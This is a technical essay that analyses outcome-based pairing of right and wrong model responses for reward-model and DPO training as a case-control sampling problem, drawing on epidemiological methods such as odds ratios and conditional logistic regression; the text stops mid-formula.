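# Outcome-based pairing of preference data as a case-control sampling problem

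## Preference pairs built from outcome labels, and the case-control study

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text and then to favour good responses over bad ones. Much of the data for the second stage consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In mathematics and programming, a common way to make such pairs is to sample many responses, check which are right, and pair a right one with a wrong one. Epidemiologists use this design in case-control studies, where they pick people who have a disease and people who do not, and then look back at how the two groups differ. They have spent more than seventy years working out which conclusions the design supports. Most of that work concerns selecting what to compare by its outcome, which is the step the two fields share.

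### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models are needed because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so comparisons between answers have to take its place. The score has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

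A reward model can be useful even when a program could check the answer, because checks take time to run and somebody has to write them. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for code and used it to choose among eight candidate solutions. The reward model took 0.31 seconds per question, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that generates unit tests and runs them.

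The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a preference dataset as a list of triples: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. If r is the reward model's score, the standard training loss for one triple, the Bradley-Terry loss, is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Both values depend only on the difference between the scores. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), notes that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt.

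Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the DPO loss in the form above, with the score r(x, y) replaced by β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Here π(y|x) is the response's probability under the policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training widens the gap in this score between the chosen and rejected responses. Any bias in the selection of pairs therefore affects the policy directly rather than through a reward model.

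### From labelled responses to pairs

An outcome label marks a single response as right or wrong. It may come from an answer checker, unit tests or a judge. Outcome-based pairing uses these labels to match a chosen response, labelled right, with a rejected response, labelled wrong.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) give an early and unusually explicit recipe in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They began with the chat version of Llama 2 70B and the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model wrote 30 solutions per problem, each a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer. The response pool is all the responses sampled before any pairing. A program gave each response a 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer and a 0 otherwise; nothing checked the reasoning. The share of 1s for a prompt estimates its pass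 rate, the probability p that a sampled response earns the label "right".

The labels split the pool into a winning set of right solutions and a losing set of wrong ones. The procedure pairs the first solution in each set, then the second, and so on until it has ten pairs. If it reaches the end of a set, it starts again at the top. For a prompt with 3 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, one right solution appears four times and the other two appear three times each. Ten of the wrong solutions appear once, and the other 17 never appear. The prompt's pass rate is 10 percent, but half of the entries in the resulting pairs are right.

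The procedure drops any prompt whose winning or losing set is empty, because it yields no pair. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues relaxed this by adding the dataset's human-written solution to the winning set, so they could keep problems the model never solved but still dropped those it always solved. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They trained the model on these pairs with a DPO loss plus a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response, then had the new model write fresh solutions and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K test had risen from 55.6 to 81.6 percent.

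Outcome-based pairing yields fewer pairs as the model improves. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, Pang and colleagues obtained about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers to many questions. The number fell in the last round even though they had raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, from 0.8 to 1.3.

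The recipe has stayed in use with small variations. For *CodeScaler*, Zhu and colleagues collected responses from a model during its reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems. The model wrote eight solutions per problem at each pass, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every unit test. Discarding the first 100 of 250 training steps left 52,574 pairs, on which they trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. For about 30 percent of the samples, they also added a pair whose rejected member was code for a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to give low scores to irrelevant programs. *SemOPT* (2026), on code that solves optimization problems, uses the basic recipe, pairing a winner from the correct set with a loser from the incorrect set and training with the same loss.

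Lanchantin and colleagues pair a randomly drawn right answer with a randomly drawn wrong one. They skip any prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, which removed about half of each batch of their mathematics problems. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also draws the right answer at random, but pairs it with the wrong answer that an existing reward model scores highest.

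### Choosing first or judging first

The older way to collect preferences is to pair responses before labelling them. A labeller sees two responses and says which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". "Chosen" then has a weaker meaning because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. A model can still learn from the comparison when both responses are right or both are wrong.

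Epidemiologists describe this difference with the terms "prospective" and "retrospective". In *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*, Cornfield calls a study prospective if it begins with groups of people, such as smokers and non-smokers, and counts who later falls ill. A retrospective study begins with the ill and the well and asks how many in each group had smoked. Outcome-based pairing is retrospective in this sense because the label decides which responses enter the data. Asking a person to compare two responses is prospective because the responses were in the data before anyone knew the verdict. The prospective analogy is looser, since each member of a prospective study has their own outcome, whereas the labeller gives one verdict on the pair.

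Preference pairs can be selected by outcome whether humans or machines supply the labels. Lambert describes datasets built by rating every response on its own and then pairing the best-rated one with a random lower-rated one. This is selection by outcome, with grades in place of right and wrong. A human comparison project also moves toward selection by outcome if it lets labellers declare ties and then discards them.

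### The case-control study

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, supply the classic example. Between April 1948 and October 1949, interviewers visited patients with lung cancer in London hospitals and asked about their smoking. For each of them they also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex, in the same five-year age group and, with a few exceptions, in the same hospital at about the same time. The patients with cancer are the cases, the others the controls, and smoking is the exposure: the characteristic whose relation to the outcome is under study. A case and the control chosen to resemble it form a matched set. The counts for men were:

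| | Cases (lung cancer) | Controls (other diseases) |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |
| Total | 649 | 649 |

Investigators start from the outcome because it is rare. Doll and Hill quote a death rate from lung cancer of 10.6 per 100,000 men a year in the late 1930s. At that rate, a prospective study would have needed to follow about six million men for a year to observe 649 deaths. The review *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* recommends thinking of a case-control study as a shortcut through such an imaginary prospective study. The cases have already accumulated in a source population, and investigators sample controls to estimate how common the exposure is in that population.

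The natural summary of the table is the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome with the exposure divided by the odds without it. Among smokers the odds are 647 to 622, or 1.04. Among non-smokers they are 2 to 27, or 0.074. The odds ratio is therefore 14, where 1 would mean no association. This estimate is imprecise because only two of the cases were non-smokers. A standard calculation that ignores the matching gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 59.

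Selecting subjects by outcome preserves the odds ratio but not the risk. If Doll and Hill had interviewed ten times as many controls and found the same habits, 6,220 smokers and 270 non-smokers, the odds ratio would still be 14, because the factor of ten cancels. But the share of smokers in the table who have cancer would drop from 51 percent to 9 percent. Neither percentage is a smoker's risk of cancer, because both depend on how many controls the investigators chose to interview. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* states that a conventional case-control study gives no estimate of absolute risk, the probability of the outcome itself. Cornfield's formulas can convert the table into risks, but only with P, the share of the whole population that has the disease, which has to come from another source. If P were 1 in 1,000, the men's table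 would imply about 104 cases per 100,000 smokers and 7 per 100,000 non-smokers.

When the outcome is that rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the two risks. The two ratios diverge when the outcome is common, as right answers often are. If responses with some feature are right 80 percent of the time and those without it 50 percent, the odds ratio is 4 but the ratio of probabilities is only 1.6.

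The odds ratio also depends on choosing controls independently of exposure, as Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) state in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*. If smoking causes some of the other diseases that put people in hospital, hospital controls smoke more than the population does, and the odds ratio comes out too low. Selection bias is a distortion like this one, created by the rule that decides who enters the study. Confounding, by contrast, is an association already present in the source population because a common cause affects both the exposure and the outcome, so even a perfect sample would reproduce it.

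### How the two designs correspond

None of the works named so far connects preference pairs with case-control studies. The table below is an inference from comparing the two procedures.

| Case-control study | Outcome-based pairing |
|---|---|
| Subject | Response |
| Case | Right response (chosen) |
| Control | Wrong response (rejected) |
| Matched set | Responses to the same prompt |
| Exposure | Feature of the response, such as its length |
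| Source population | Response pool |
| Absolute risk | Pass rate |

Calling the right answer the case and the wrong one the control is a convention; swapping them turns an odds ratio of 4 into one of 1/4 and changes nothing else. The match on the prompt is much tighter than any Doll and Hill could arrange. Two men of the same age in the same hospital still differ in many ways that preceded their illness, whereas two responses to one prompt share the whole question, including its difficulty. This removes difficulty as a confounder, which matters because hard questions may well draw both longer answers and more wrong ones. Every outcome-based pair is discordant on the label, meaning that its two responses have different labels, but it may not be discordant on a given feature. A pair of equally long responses, for example, carries no information about how length relates to correctness.

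Actual pipelines most visibly violate the requirement in the source population row. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* requires that a control be someone who would have counted as a case if they had developed the disease. A wrong GSM8K solution meets this requirement because it would have gone into the winning set if its final answer had been correct. The human-written solutions that Pang and colleagues added do not come from the model's pool, and neither does *CodeScaler*'s code for other problems. In both instances, a feature may separate chosen from rejected responses simply because the two have different origins.

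Neither the case-control study nor the preference pairs give absolute risk. Doll and Hill had no count of the population their patients came from. The maker of a preference dataset has labelled the entire pool and can calculate the pass rate, but discards it when forming pairs. The zero point of the reward model's scores is therefore arbitrary, so the model can rank two answers to a question without indicating whether either is likely to be right. This matters in practice because a Bradley-Terry score has no guaranteed minimum for invalid input, so a program that does not parse might outscore a working one. Zhu and colleagues prevented this by passing the score r through ln(1 + e^r), which is always positive, and giving invalid code a score of zero.

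The epidemiology of case-control studies can help with estimating a reward model, but it has little to offer on optimizing a policy against that model. Even the estimation differs in scope. An epidemiologist names one exposure in advance, measures a few other characteristics to hold them fixed, and reports an estimate for that exposure. A reward model has no named exposure. It estimates a whole scoring function over texts, and any feature that separates right from wrong in the pairs can gain weight in it. Some of these features will be spurious, meaning that they predict the label in the training pairs but do not make a response better. Optimization then adds a problem that Doll and Hill did not face. Their odds ratio described patients who already existed, while a policy is trained to produce new responses that score well, and these may resemble nothing in the pool from which the pairs came.

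Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence of how badly that second step can go. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on 44,000 programming problems with different reward models as the only source of reward. Under a general-purpose reward model from the company Skywork, responses rapidly grew very long, reward scores fell and training collapsed. Under AceCodeRM, whose pairs also come from test results but with a looser standard of correctness, performance declined steadily. With *CodeScaler*, training stayed stable and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 25.0 to 39.6 percent. The Skywork collapse is not a clear case of a policy exploiting its reward, since the reward was falling. Better pairs also don't fully explain *CodeScaler*'s stability. In a separate test, the syntax check and the reshaped score improved results with Skywork's model too, from 18.5 to 20.7 percent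 on one of the benchmarks, with no change to the pairs used to train it.

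## What the pairwise loss estimates when pairs are selected by outcome

Half the responses in outcome-based pairs are correct, regardless of the proportion in the pool. This change in proportion does not distort the scores a reward model learns if the log-odds of being correct are the sum of a prompt term and a response term. The reasoning is the same as for Doll and Hill's data, where multiplying the controls by ten left the odds ratio at 14, except that here it applies within each prompt.

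### The prompt term cancels

Let q(x, y) be the probability that response y to prompt x is right. Its odds are q/(1 − q), and the model writes their logarithm as a sum:

log[ q(x, y) / (1 − q(x, y)) ] = a(x) + r(x, y).

The term a(x) belongs to the prompt and is low when the question is hard. The term r(x, y) is what the response adds.

Now take two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, whose labels are independent of each other. The probability that only y₁ is right is q₁(1 − q₂), and the probability that only y₂ is right is q₂(1 − q₁). Given that exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is y₁ is therefore

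q₁(1 − q₂) / [ q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁) ].

Dividing top and bottom by (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) turns this into the odds of y₁ over the sum of the two odds. Both odds contain the factor e^a(x), which cancels, and what remains is

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

Suppose y₁ has an 80 percent chance of being right and y₂ a 50 percent chance. Their odds of being right are 4 and 1, so if only one is right, it is y₁ with probability 0.8. If a harder prompt lowers both odds a hundredfold, the chances drop to 3.8 and 1.0 percent, but the probability that y₁ is the right one, given that only one is right, is still 0.8.

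Real pipelines usually draw one response from the right ones and another from the wrong ones, instead of drawing two at random and keeping the pair if their labels differ, so the derivation must cover this case too. If π(y|x) is the policy's probability of writing y and p is the pass rate, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of drawing y from the right responses as π(y|x) q(x, y)/p, and from the wrong ones as π(y|x)(1 − q(x, y))/(1 − p). For a given pair of texts, the probability that y₁ came from the right set and y₂ from the wrong set contains the same policy and pass-rate factors as the probability of the reverse. These factors cancel when the two probabilities are compared, leaving the same logistic function.

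Breslow and Day (1980), in *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, state that the conditional likelihood for patients is the same whether investigators sampled prospectively or retrospectively. For one case and one control per set, they describe it as an ordinary logistic regression with no intercept, in which each pair is one observation and the predictors are the differences in exposure between case and control. The negative log of that likelihood is the Bradley-Terry loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise calls reward-model training logistic regression on reward differences, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace the version with linear scores to work from 1973. The main difference is in r, which is a weighted sum of a few measured exposures in epidemiology and a neural network in reward modeling.

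The method extends to sets larger than a pair. With one right response and several wrong ones to the same prompt, the likelihood is e^r for the right response divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses, right and wrong.

### What survives the selection

A similar result for unmatched studies shows more directly what selection by outcome changes. *Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, another chapter by Breslow and Day, assumes investigators include each case with probability s₁ and each control with probability s₀. Among the people included, the log-odds of disease still follow the logistic model with the same coefficients, but the intercept changes by log(s₁/s₀). For a prompt with 3 right and 27 wrong responses, keeping all the right ones and a random 3 of the wrong ones adds log 9, or about 2.2, to every response's log-odds of being right and leaves the differences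 between responses unchanged.

This argument treats each inclusion as a separate decision, but most studies fix the numbers of cases and controls in advance. For this design, Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that fitting the logistic model to case-control data as if it were prospective gives valid odds ratios and valid large-sample variances. As Breslow and Day explain, the result holds without any assumption about how the exposures are distributed. This helps with text because nobody can write down the distribution of a model's responses.

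The result depends on the logistic curve. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) cites a proof by Kagan that no other link between predictors and probability has this property. The choice of curve matters for reward models because Sun and colleagues also describe a version of the pairwise model that uses the normal curve. If the normal curve determined each response's probability of being correct, the prompt term would no longer cancel. Suppose one response scored a point higher than another. On a prompt where the lower-scoring response is right half the time, the higher-scoring one would be the right member of a split pair with probability 0.84. On a prompt hard enough to lower both scores by three points, the probability would be 0.95.

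The other condition is that, for a given prompt, selection depends only on the response's label. The fraction selected may differ between prompts, so a pipeline can use every wrong answer to an easy question and a tenth of the wrong answers to a hard one. Selecting particular kinds of wrong answer, such as those an existing reward model scores highest, violates the condition.

Even when both conditions hold, the pairs do not identify the absolute risk. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021) points out that a single case-control study also does not identify the distribution of exposures in the population, so the pairs alone do not show how common a feature was in the pool.

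Matching also removes the effect of whatever the members of a set share. Breslow and Day show that a variable with the same value for case and control contributes nothing to the likelihood, so its coefficient cannot be estimated, although its interactions with variables that differ within the pair can be. They analyse a study of endometrial cancer in a retirement community near Los Angeles, which matched 63 patients to women of nearly the same age. The pairs could not show whether age raises the risk, but they could show whether age changes the effect of gall-bladder disease. Among women under 70, there were seven pairs in which only the patient had a history of gall-bladder disease and one in which only the control did, for an odds ratio of 7. Among older women the counts were six and four, for an odds ratio of 1.5, although with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance. Similarly,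 a reward model trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt can learn that worked-out steps help more on algebra than on trivia, but not that algebra is harder.

### Scoring one response at a time

A pointwise outcome reward model avoids losing a(x). It predicts the label from one prompt and one response, using the ordinary classification loss, which is −log σ(s) for a right response and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a wrong one, where s is the model's score. If developers train it on the whole pool, s estimates the full log-odds, a(x) + r(x, y). The score can then indicate that an answer is probably wrong even when it is the best of eight. Training can also use prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, which pairing discards, but these mostly help estimate a(x) because they contain no contrast between right and wrong responses to the same question.

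Sun and colleagues argue for a related method, which splits each preference pair into a winner and a loser, trains an ordinary classifier on the separate responses, and uses its log-odds as the reward. They reason that choosing among responses requires only ranking them correctly, so a reward model does not need accurate preference probabilities. In more than 12,000 training runs with six base language models, they found such classifiers an effective alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss. But their labels recorded which response won a comparison, so the classifier learned a response's chance of winning rather than its chance of being correct.

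Training a pointwise model on outcome-based pairs instead of the pool reintroduces the selection effect. When every prompt has equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the predicted log-odds shift by log((1 − p)/p), where p is the prompt's pass rate. For a prompt with a pass rate of 10 percent, the model would predict a 79 percent probability of being right for a response that is right 30 percent of the time. A developer who kept the pass rates could subtract the shift afterwards.

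A less obvious problem arises if the classifier does not model the prompt well. Pearce (2016), in *Analysis of matched case-control studies*, warns that matching does not by itself remove confounding by the matched factor and can introduce it. He constructs a population in which an exposure doubles the odds of disease among both young and old, and young people are exposed more often. He matches 390 cases to 390 controls by age group. An analysis that ignores age gives an odds ratio of 1.68. Only the case was exposed in 96 pairs and only the control in 48, so comparing within pairs gives 96/48, the correct value of 2. The estimate of 1.68 is too low because matching on age also makes the controls' exposure more similar to that of the cases.

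Prompts can have the same role here as age. If the policy gives long answers to some questions and short answers to others, the right and wrong responses in a pair will be similar in length, and a classifier that models the prompt poorly will tend to underestimate how strongly length is associated with correctness. The pairwise loss does not require modeling the prompt term, which is its main statistical advantage over a pointwise loss on the same pairs.

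### Why a separate intercept for each pair squares the odds ratio

Giving each pair its own intercept in the ordinary classification loss makes the estimate worse, because it exaggerates every effect. *Classical Methods of Analysis of Matched Data*, by Breslow and Day, reports 29 pairs from the Los Angeles study in which only the patient had taken oestrogen and 3 in which only the control had. In the other 31 pairs, both women had taken it or neither had, so those pairs don't affect the estimated odds ratio. The conditional estimate is 29/3, or 9.67. Ordinary logistic regression with one intercept per pair gives the square of that, about 93.

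The error comes from fitting a separate intercept for each pair. Let β be the log odds ratio for oestrogen and α the intercept of a pair in which only one woman took it. The model gives the oestrogen user a probability σ(α + β) of being the patient and the other woman a probability σ(α). Since the pair contains exactly one patient, the best-fitting α makes these probabilities add up to 1, so α = −β/2 and the user's probability is σ(β/2). The best-fitting β makes this equal to 29/32, the share of the 32 informative pairs in which the user was the patient. The estimate of β is therefore 2 log(29/3), twice what it should be. The conditional likelihood sets σ(β) equal to 29/32 instead, which gives the correct estimate, log(29/3).

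Adding more pairs does not reduce the error, because each new pair adds an intercept with only two observations to estimate it. Including more cases and controls in each set does reduce it. Breslow and Day report that with two cases and two controls per set, a true odds ratio of 2 is estimated as about 2.5. With ten of each, the error is about 4 percent for a true odds ratio of 2 and 15 percent for one of 10. For pairs, Abrevaya (1997) shows in *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model* that halving the separate-intercept estimate of β gives exactly the conditional estimate.

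Reward models have no explicit intercept for each prompt, but a large network that reads the prompt might memorise something close to one. If it did so while training pointwise on a single pair per prompt, the algebra suggests that its score differences would be about twice as large as they should be. This would not affect best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it would affect reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. A pointwise model trained on a pool of 30 responses per prompt should have much less of this bias, at least where right and wrong responses are both plentiful.

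Epidemiologists do not always need the conditional method. In *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?*, Kuo, Duan and Grady (2018) simulated age-matched studies and analysed them with age as an ordinary predictor and no intercept per pair. This worked about as well as the conditional model unless exposed and unexposed people differed greatly in age. With an average gap of 20 years, the ordinary model underestimated the effect by more than 5 percent. Pearce's rule is that a pair-matched analysis is necessary when the matching is truly individual, as with siblings. Two responses to one prompt resemble siblings more than strangers of the same age, so the conditional likelihood is the safer choice when there are only a few responses per prompt.

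### When the verdict is fixed

The correspondence is weakest in its assumption that q(x, y) lies strictly between 0 and 1, which is never true for an answer checker. A program that compares the final answer with a reference always returns the same result for the same text, so q is either 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite.

With human labellers, the randomness comes from differences between annotators. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each response yᵢ has a fixed value rᵢ, which each annotator misjudges by their own amount. If the difference between an annotator's two errors follows a logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂). A checker has no such variation because it returns the same result each time it runs on the same response.

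In the recipe of Pang and colleagues, a correct solution that enters four pairs is the chosen response in all four. *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a 2012 review, mentions a sports team to which a standard Bradley-Terry model would assign infinite worth. This happens to any team that never loses, because a higher score always improves the fit. Likewise, a reward model flexible enough to score every chosen response above its rejected partner can always reduce the loss further by widening the gaps between their scores. In DPO, where the score is a log-ratio of probabilities, this pushes the probability of the rejected response towards zero relative to the chosen one. Sun and colleagues cite a warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO can overfit for this reason when preferences are deterministic.

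*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the drift of predicted preferences towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty to the loss that keeps the best score difference finite. This solves the numerical problem, but the size of the resulting scores then depends partly on the strength of the penalty. If developers stop training early instead, it depends partly on when they stop.

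The model makes sense again if the probability is conditional on the features the reward model uses, not on the full text. Lambert explains that a reward model usually has a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a score. Responses with the same internal state therefore get the same score, though some may be right and others wrong. Let q(x, φ) be the share of right responses among those with features φ that the policy would write to prompt x. This share can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the pairwise loss estimates its log-odds. Epidemiologists use risk in the same sense. Each of Doll and Hill's patients either had lung cancer or did not, but a smoker's risk describes the group of people with the same recorded habits.

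However, log-odds defined this way depend on which policy generated the responses. In an example with invented numbers, two policies each generate 100 responses to the same prompt, and a reward model can detect only whether a response is long.

| | Policy A: right | Policy A: wrong | Policy B: right | Policy B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 32 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Short | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

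Policy A writes at length when it is working carefully, and its odds ratio for length is 4. Policy B writes at length when it is stuck, and its odds ratio is 1/3. The checker would give any particular text the same label in both pools, so only the mix of texts differs. Yet pairs from policy A teach the reward model to add 1.4 points for length, while pairs from policy B teach it to subtract 1.1, and each score is correct for its own pool.

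Selecting pairs by outcome preserves the pool's odds ratios, but those ratios describe only the policy that generated the pool. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so an estimate that is unbiased for the original policy may be biased for a later one. Pang and colleagues sampled new responses in every round, which may help the pairs reflect the current policy.

A better reward model reduces the dependence. One that checked each step of the arithmetic would use features that separate right solutions from wrong ones regardless of who wrote them. Its log-odds would approach infinity again, so the scale of its scores would mean little, but its ranking would be sound. Capable reward models probably fall in between, with some features that come close to verifying the solution and others that only correlate with correctness. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model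 by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use. Held-out pairs from the same policy would not reveal the problem in the table, though, so testing for it requires responses from a different policy.

### When the scoring function cannot fit

The results so far assume that the reward model can represent the log-odds exactly. If it cannot, the model is misspecified, and the distribution of the training pairs affects which approximation it learns. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a theorem about this for ordinary preference data, in which a policy π writes both responses and a randomly chosen person picks one. They first show that the best Bradley-Terry reward gives the correct average probability that each response beats one drawn from π, though it may get individual match-ups wrong as long as the errors average out.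 The theorem states that if it gets any match-up wrong, there is another policy that writes the same set of responses with different frequencies and has a different best reward.

The proof takes two responses, y and y′, whose predicted preference is wrong and makes y′ more common. That wrong prediction then counts for more in y's average, so the errors no longer cancel and the old rewards cannot be optimal. For example, suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. If the policy produces all three equally often, they have the same average win rate and the best rewards are equal. If half the responses are B and a quarter each are A and C, then A wins 57.5 percent of the time on average because it usually beats B, while B wins 50 percent and C 42.5 percent. The best reward model now ranks A above B and B above C, although people's preferences haven't changed.

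Right-or-wrong labels cannot produce such a cycle. If every response has its own probability of being right and selection depends only on the label, the identity at the start of this section holds for any set of probabilities between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of being right are a Bradley-Terry reward that fits perfectly. The theorem's premise is therefore false for outcome-based pairs as long as the score can be any function of the prompt and the features, though it can become true in datasets that mix in human comparisons. In purely outcome-based data, misspecification arises only when the scoring network is too limited to represent how features combine.

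Similarly, *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) shows that when a logistic model is misspecified, the coefficients fitted to a case-control sample generally change with the ratio of cases to controls. In the paper's invented example, half the population eats oatmeal and a tenth has a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the odds of disease from 0.02 to 0.37 for people with the family history and lowers them from 0.007 to 0.00005 for everyone else. The fitted model has one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history, with no interaction, so it cannot represent both effects. It gives an odds ratio for oatmeal of about 4.0 on the full population, but 0.44 on a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, which makes oatmeal appear protective.

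The reversal happens because logistic regression fits most closely where probabilities are near one half. In the full population, people without the family history almost never fall ill, so even large errors in their log-odds add little to the loss. Balancing the sample raises the probability of illness to about a quarter for those of them who do not eat oatmeal, so errors in their log-odds add much more.

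Pairing each case with a random control and fitting the same two coefficients with the Bradley-Terry loss gives an odds ratio of about 0.5, calculated from Fithian and Hastie's figures. The pairwise loss therefore also reverses the conclusion. A comparable prompt would have a pass rate of about 2 percent, and some response feature would help an uncommon approach but ruin the usual one. A reward model that can't represent this interaction would learn from the pairs to penalise the feature, even though most of the correct responses in the pool have it.

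Large networks can represent many interactions, so they are less likely to produce an error this stark than a model with two coefficients. Fithian and Hastie still consider perfect specification unattainable in practice, because even a thousand predictors have about half a million quadratic terms, not counting cubic terms.

Munos and colleagues propose a different remedy, a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer. Because it does not have to reduce each response to a single score, it can represent cyclic preferences, and they describe it as essentially independent of the policy that generated the training data. That independence would hold only partly for outcome-based pairs. If such a model could detect only the length of the responses, it would still learn opposite rules from policies A and B.

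## How the selection rule changes what is learned

If selection depends only on a response's label, the pairs still give the right score differences. Most pipelines also select on something else, often unintentionally. Prompts with middling pass rates supply far more pairs than easy or hard ones, and this changes which prompts' mistakes dominate training. Many pipelines also pick particular answers, such as the shortest correct one or the one an existing reward model rates highest, and this changes the learned scores.

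### Which prompts supply the pairs

Suppose a model writes k independent responses to a prompt with pass rate p. There are k(k − 1)/2 ways to pick two of them, and any two have different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected number of right-wrong pairs is therefore

k(k − 1) p(1 − p).

If every correct response is paired with every incorrect one, a prompt with eight responses yields an average of 14 pairs at a pass rate of 50 percent, but only 2.66 at 5 or 95 percent. A prompt yields no pairs if its responses are all correct or all incorrect, which happens about two-thirds of the time at a pass rate of 5 or 95 percent.

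The mistakes in the pairs are therefore a skewed sample of the mistakes in the pool. The table shows an invented dataset in which the prompts are split evenly among three pass rates, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the pipeline keeps every pair of one right and one wrong response.

| Pass rate | Share of all wrong responses in the pool | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 14% |
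| 50% | 33% | 72% |
| 95% | 3% | 14% |

Most of the policy's mistakes are on prompts it nearly always fails, but the reward model is trained mainly on mistakes from prompts the policy gets right half the time. Rare mistakes on easy prompts also count for about four times their share of the pool. If seven of eight responses are right, the one wrong response is the rejected response in all seven pairs, so any quirk of its wording counts seven times.

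Limiting the number of pairs per prompt reduces the imbalance. If each prompt supplies at most one pair, the ratio of pairs from prompts with a 50 percent success rate to pairs from prompts with a 5 percent success rate falls from about five to one to about three to one. Sampling more responses reduces it further, because fewer prompts have responses that all share the same label. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and paired one right and one wrong answer per mathematics problem. They obtained 5,246 pairs with two samples per problem and 16,241 with sixteen. The extra pairs come disproportionately from problems the model almost always fails or almost always solves.

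Prompts also differ in how varied the model's wrong answers are. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's answers to problems it sometimes solved. The model seldom erred on some problems, but its wrong answers to them varied, while on others it failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Taking many pairs from a problem of the second kind mostly teaches a reward model to recognise one mistake.

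If the reward model can represent how a feature's effect varies between prompts, uneven pair counts make its estimates less precise where pairs are scarce but do not bias them. If it cannot, it learns an average dominated by the prompts with the most pairs. Suppose half the responses to every prompt are long, and length triples the odds of being right on prompts with a 50 percent pass rate but cuts them to a third on prompts with a 5 percent pass rate. A reward model with a single coefficient for length, trained on all the pairs from equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, would learn an odds ratio of about 2.1 and reward length on every prompt. With the same number of pairs from each prompt, the two effects would almost cancel, giving an odds ratio of 1.03.

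*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) contains a small experiment in which changing only the pair counts reverses a ranking. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and any change that makes the first response more likely makes the second less likely. When 50 of 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the three responses probabilities of 47, 21 and 32 percent, so the best response became the least likely. With ten comparisons of each kind, the probabilities were 21, 48 and 31 percent. The many comparisons that favoured the first response over the third had also pushed the second down, because the policy could not adjust the first and second separately. A large language model is far less constrained, so a reversal this complete is less likely, but it also shares parameters between prompts.

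### When selection depends on the response

Let s(c, x, y) be the probability that the pipeline keeps response y to prompt x when its label is c, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. As before, q is the probability that the response is right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a kept response is right are

[ q / (1 − q) ] × [ s(1, x, y) / s(0, x, y) ].

The logarithm of the first factor is a(x) + r(x, y), the prompt term plus the response term. The prompt term cancels within a pair, so the reward model learns

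r(x, y) + log s(1, x, y) − log s(0, x, y),

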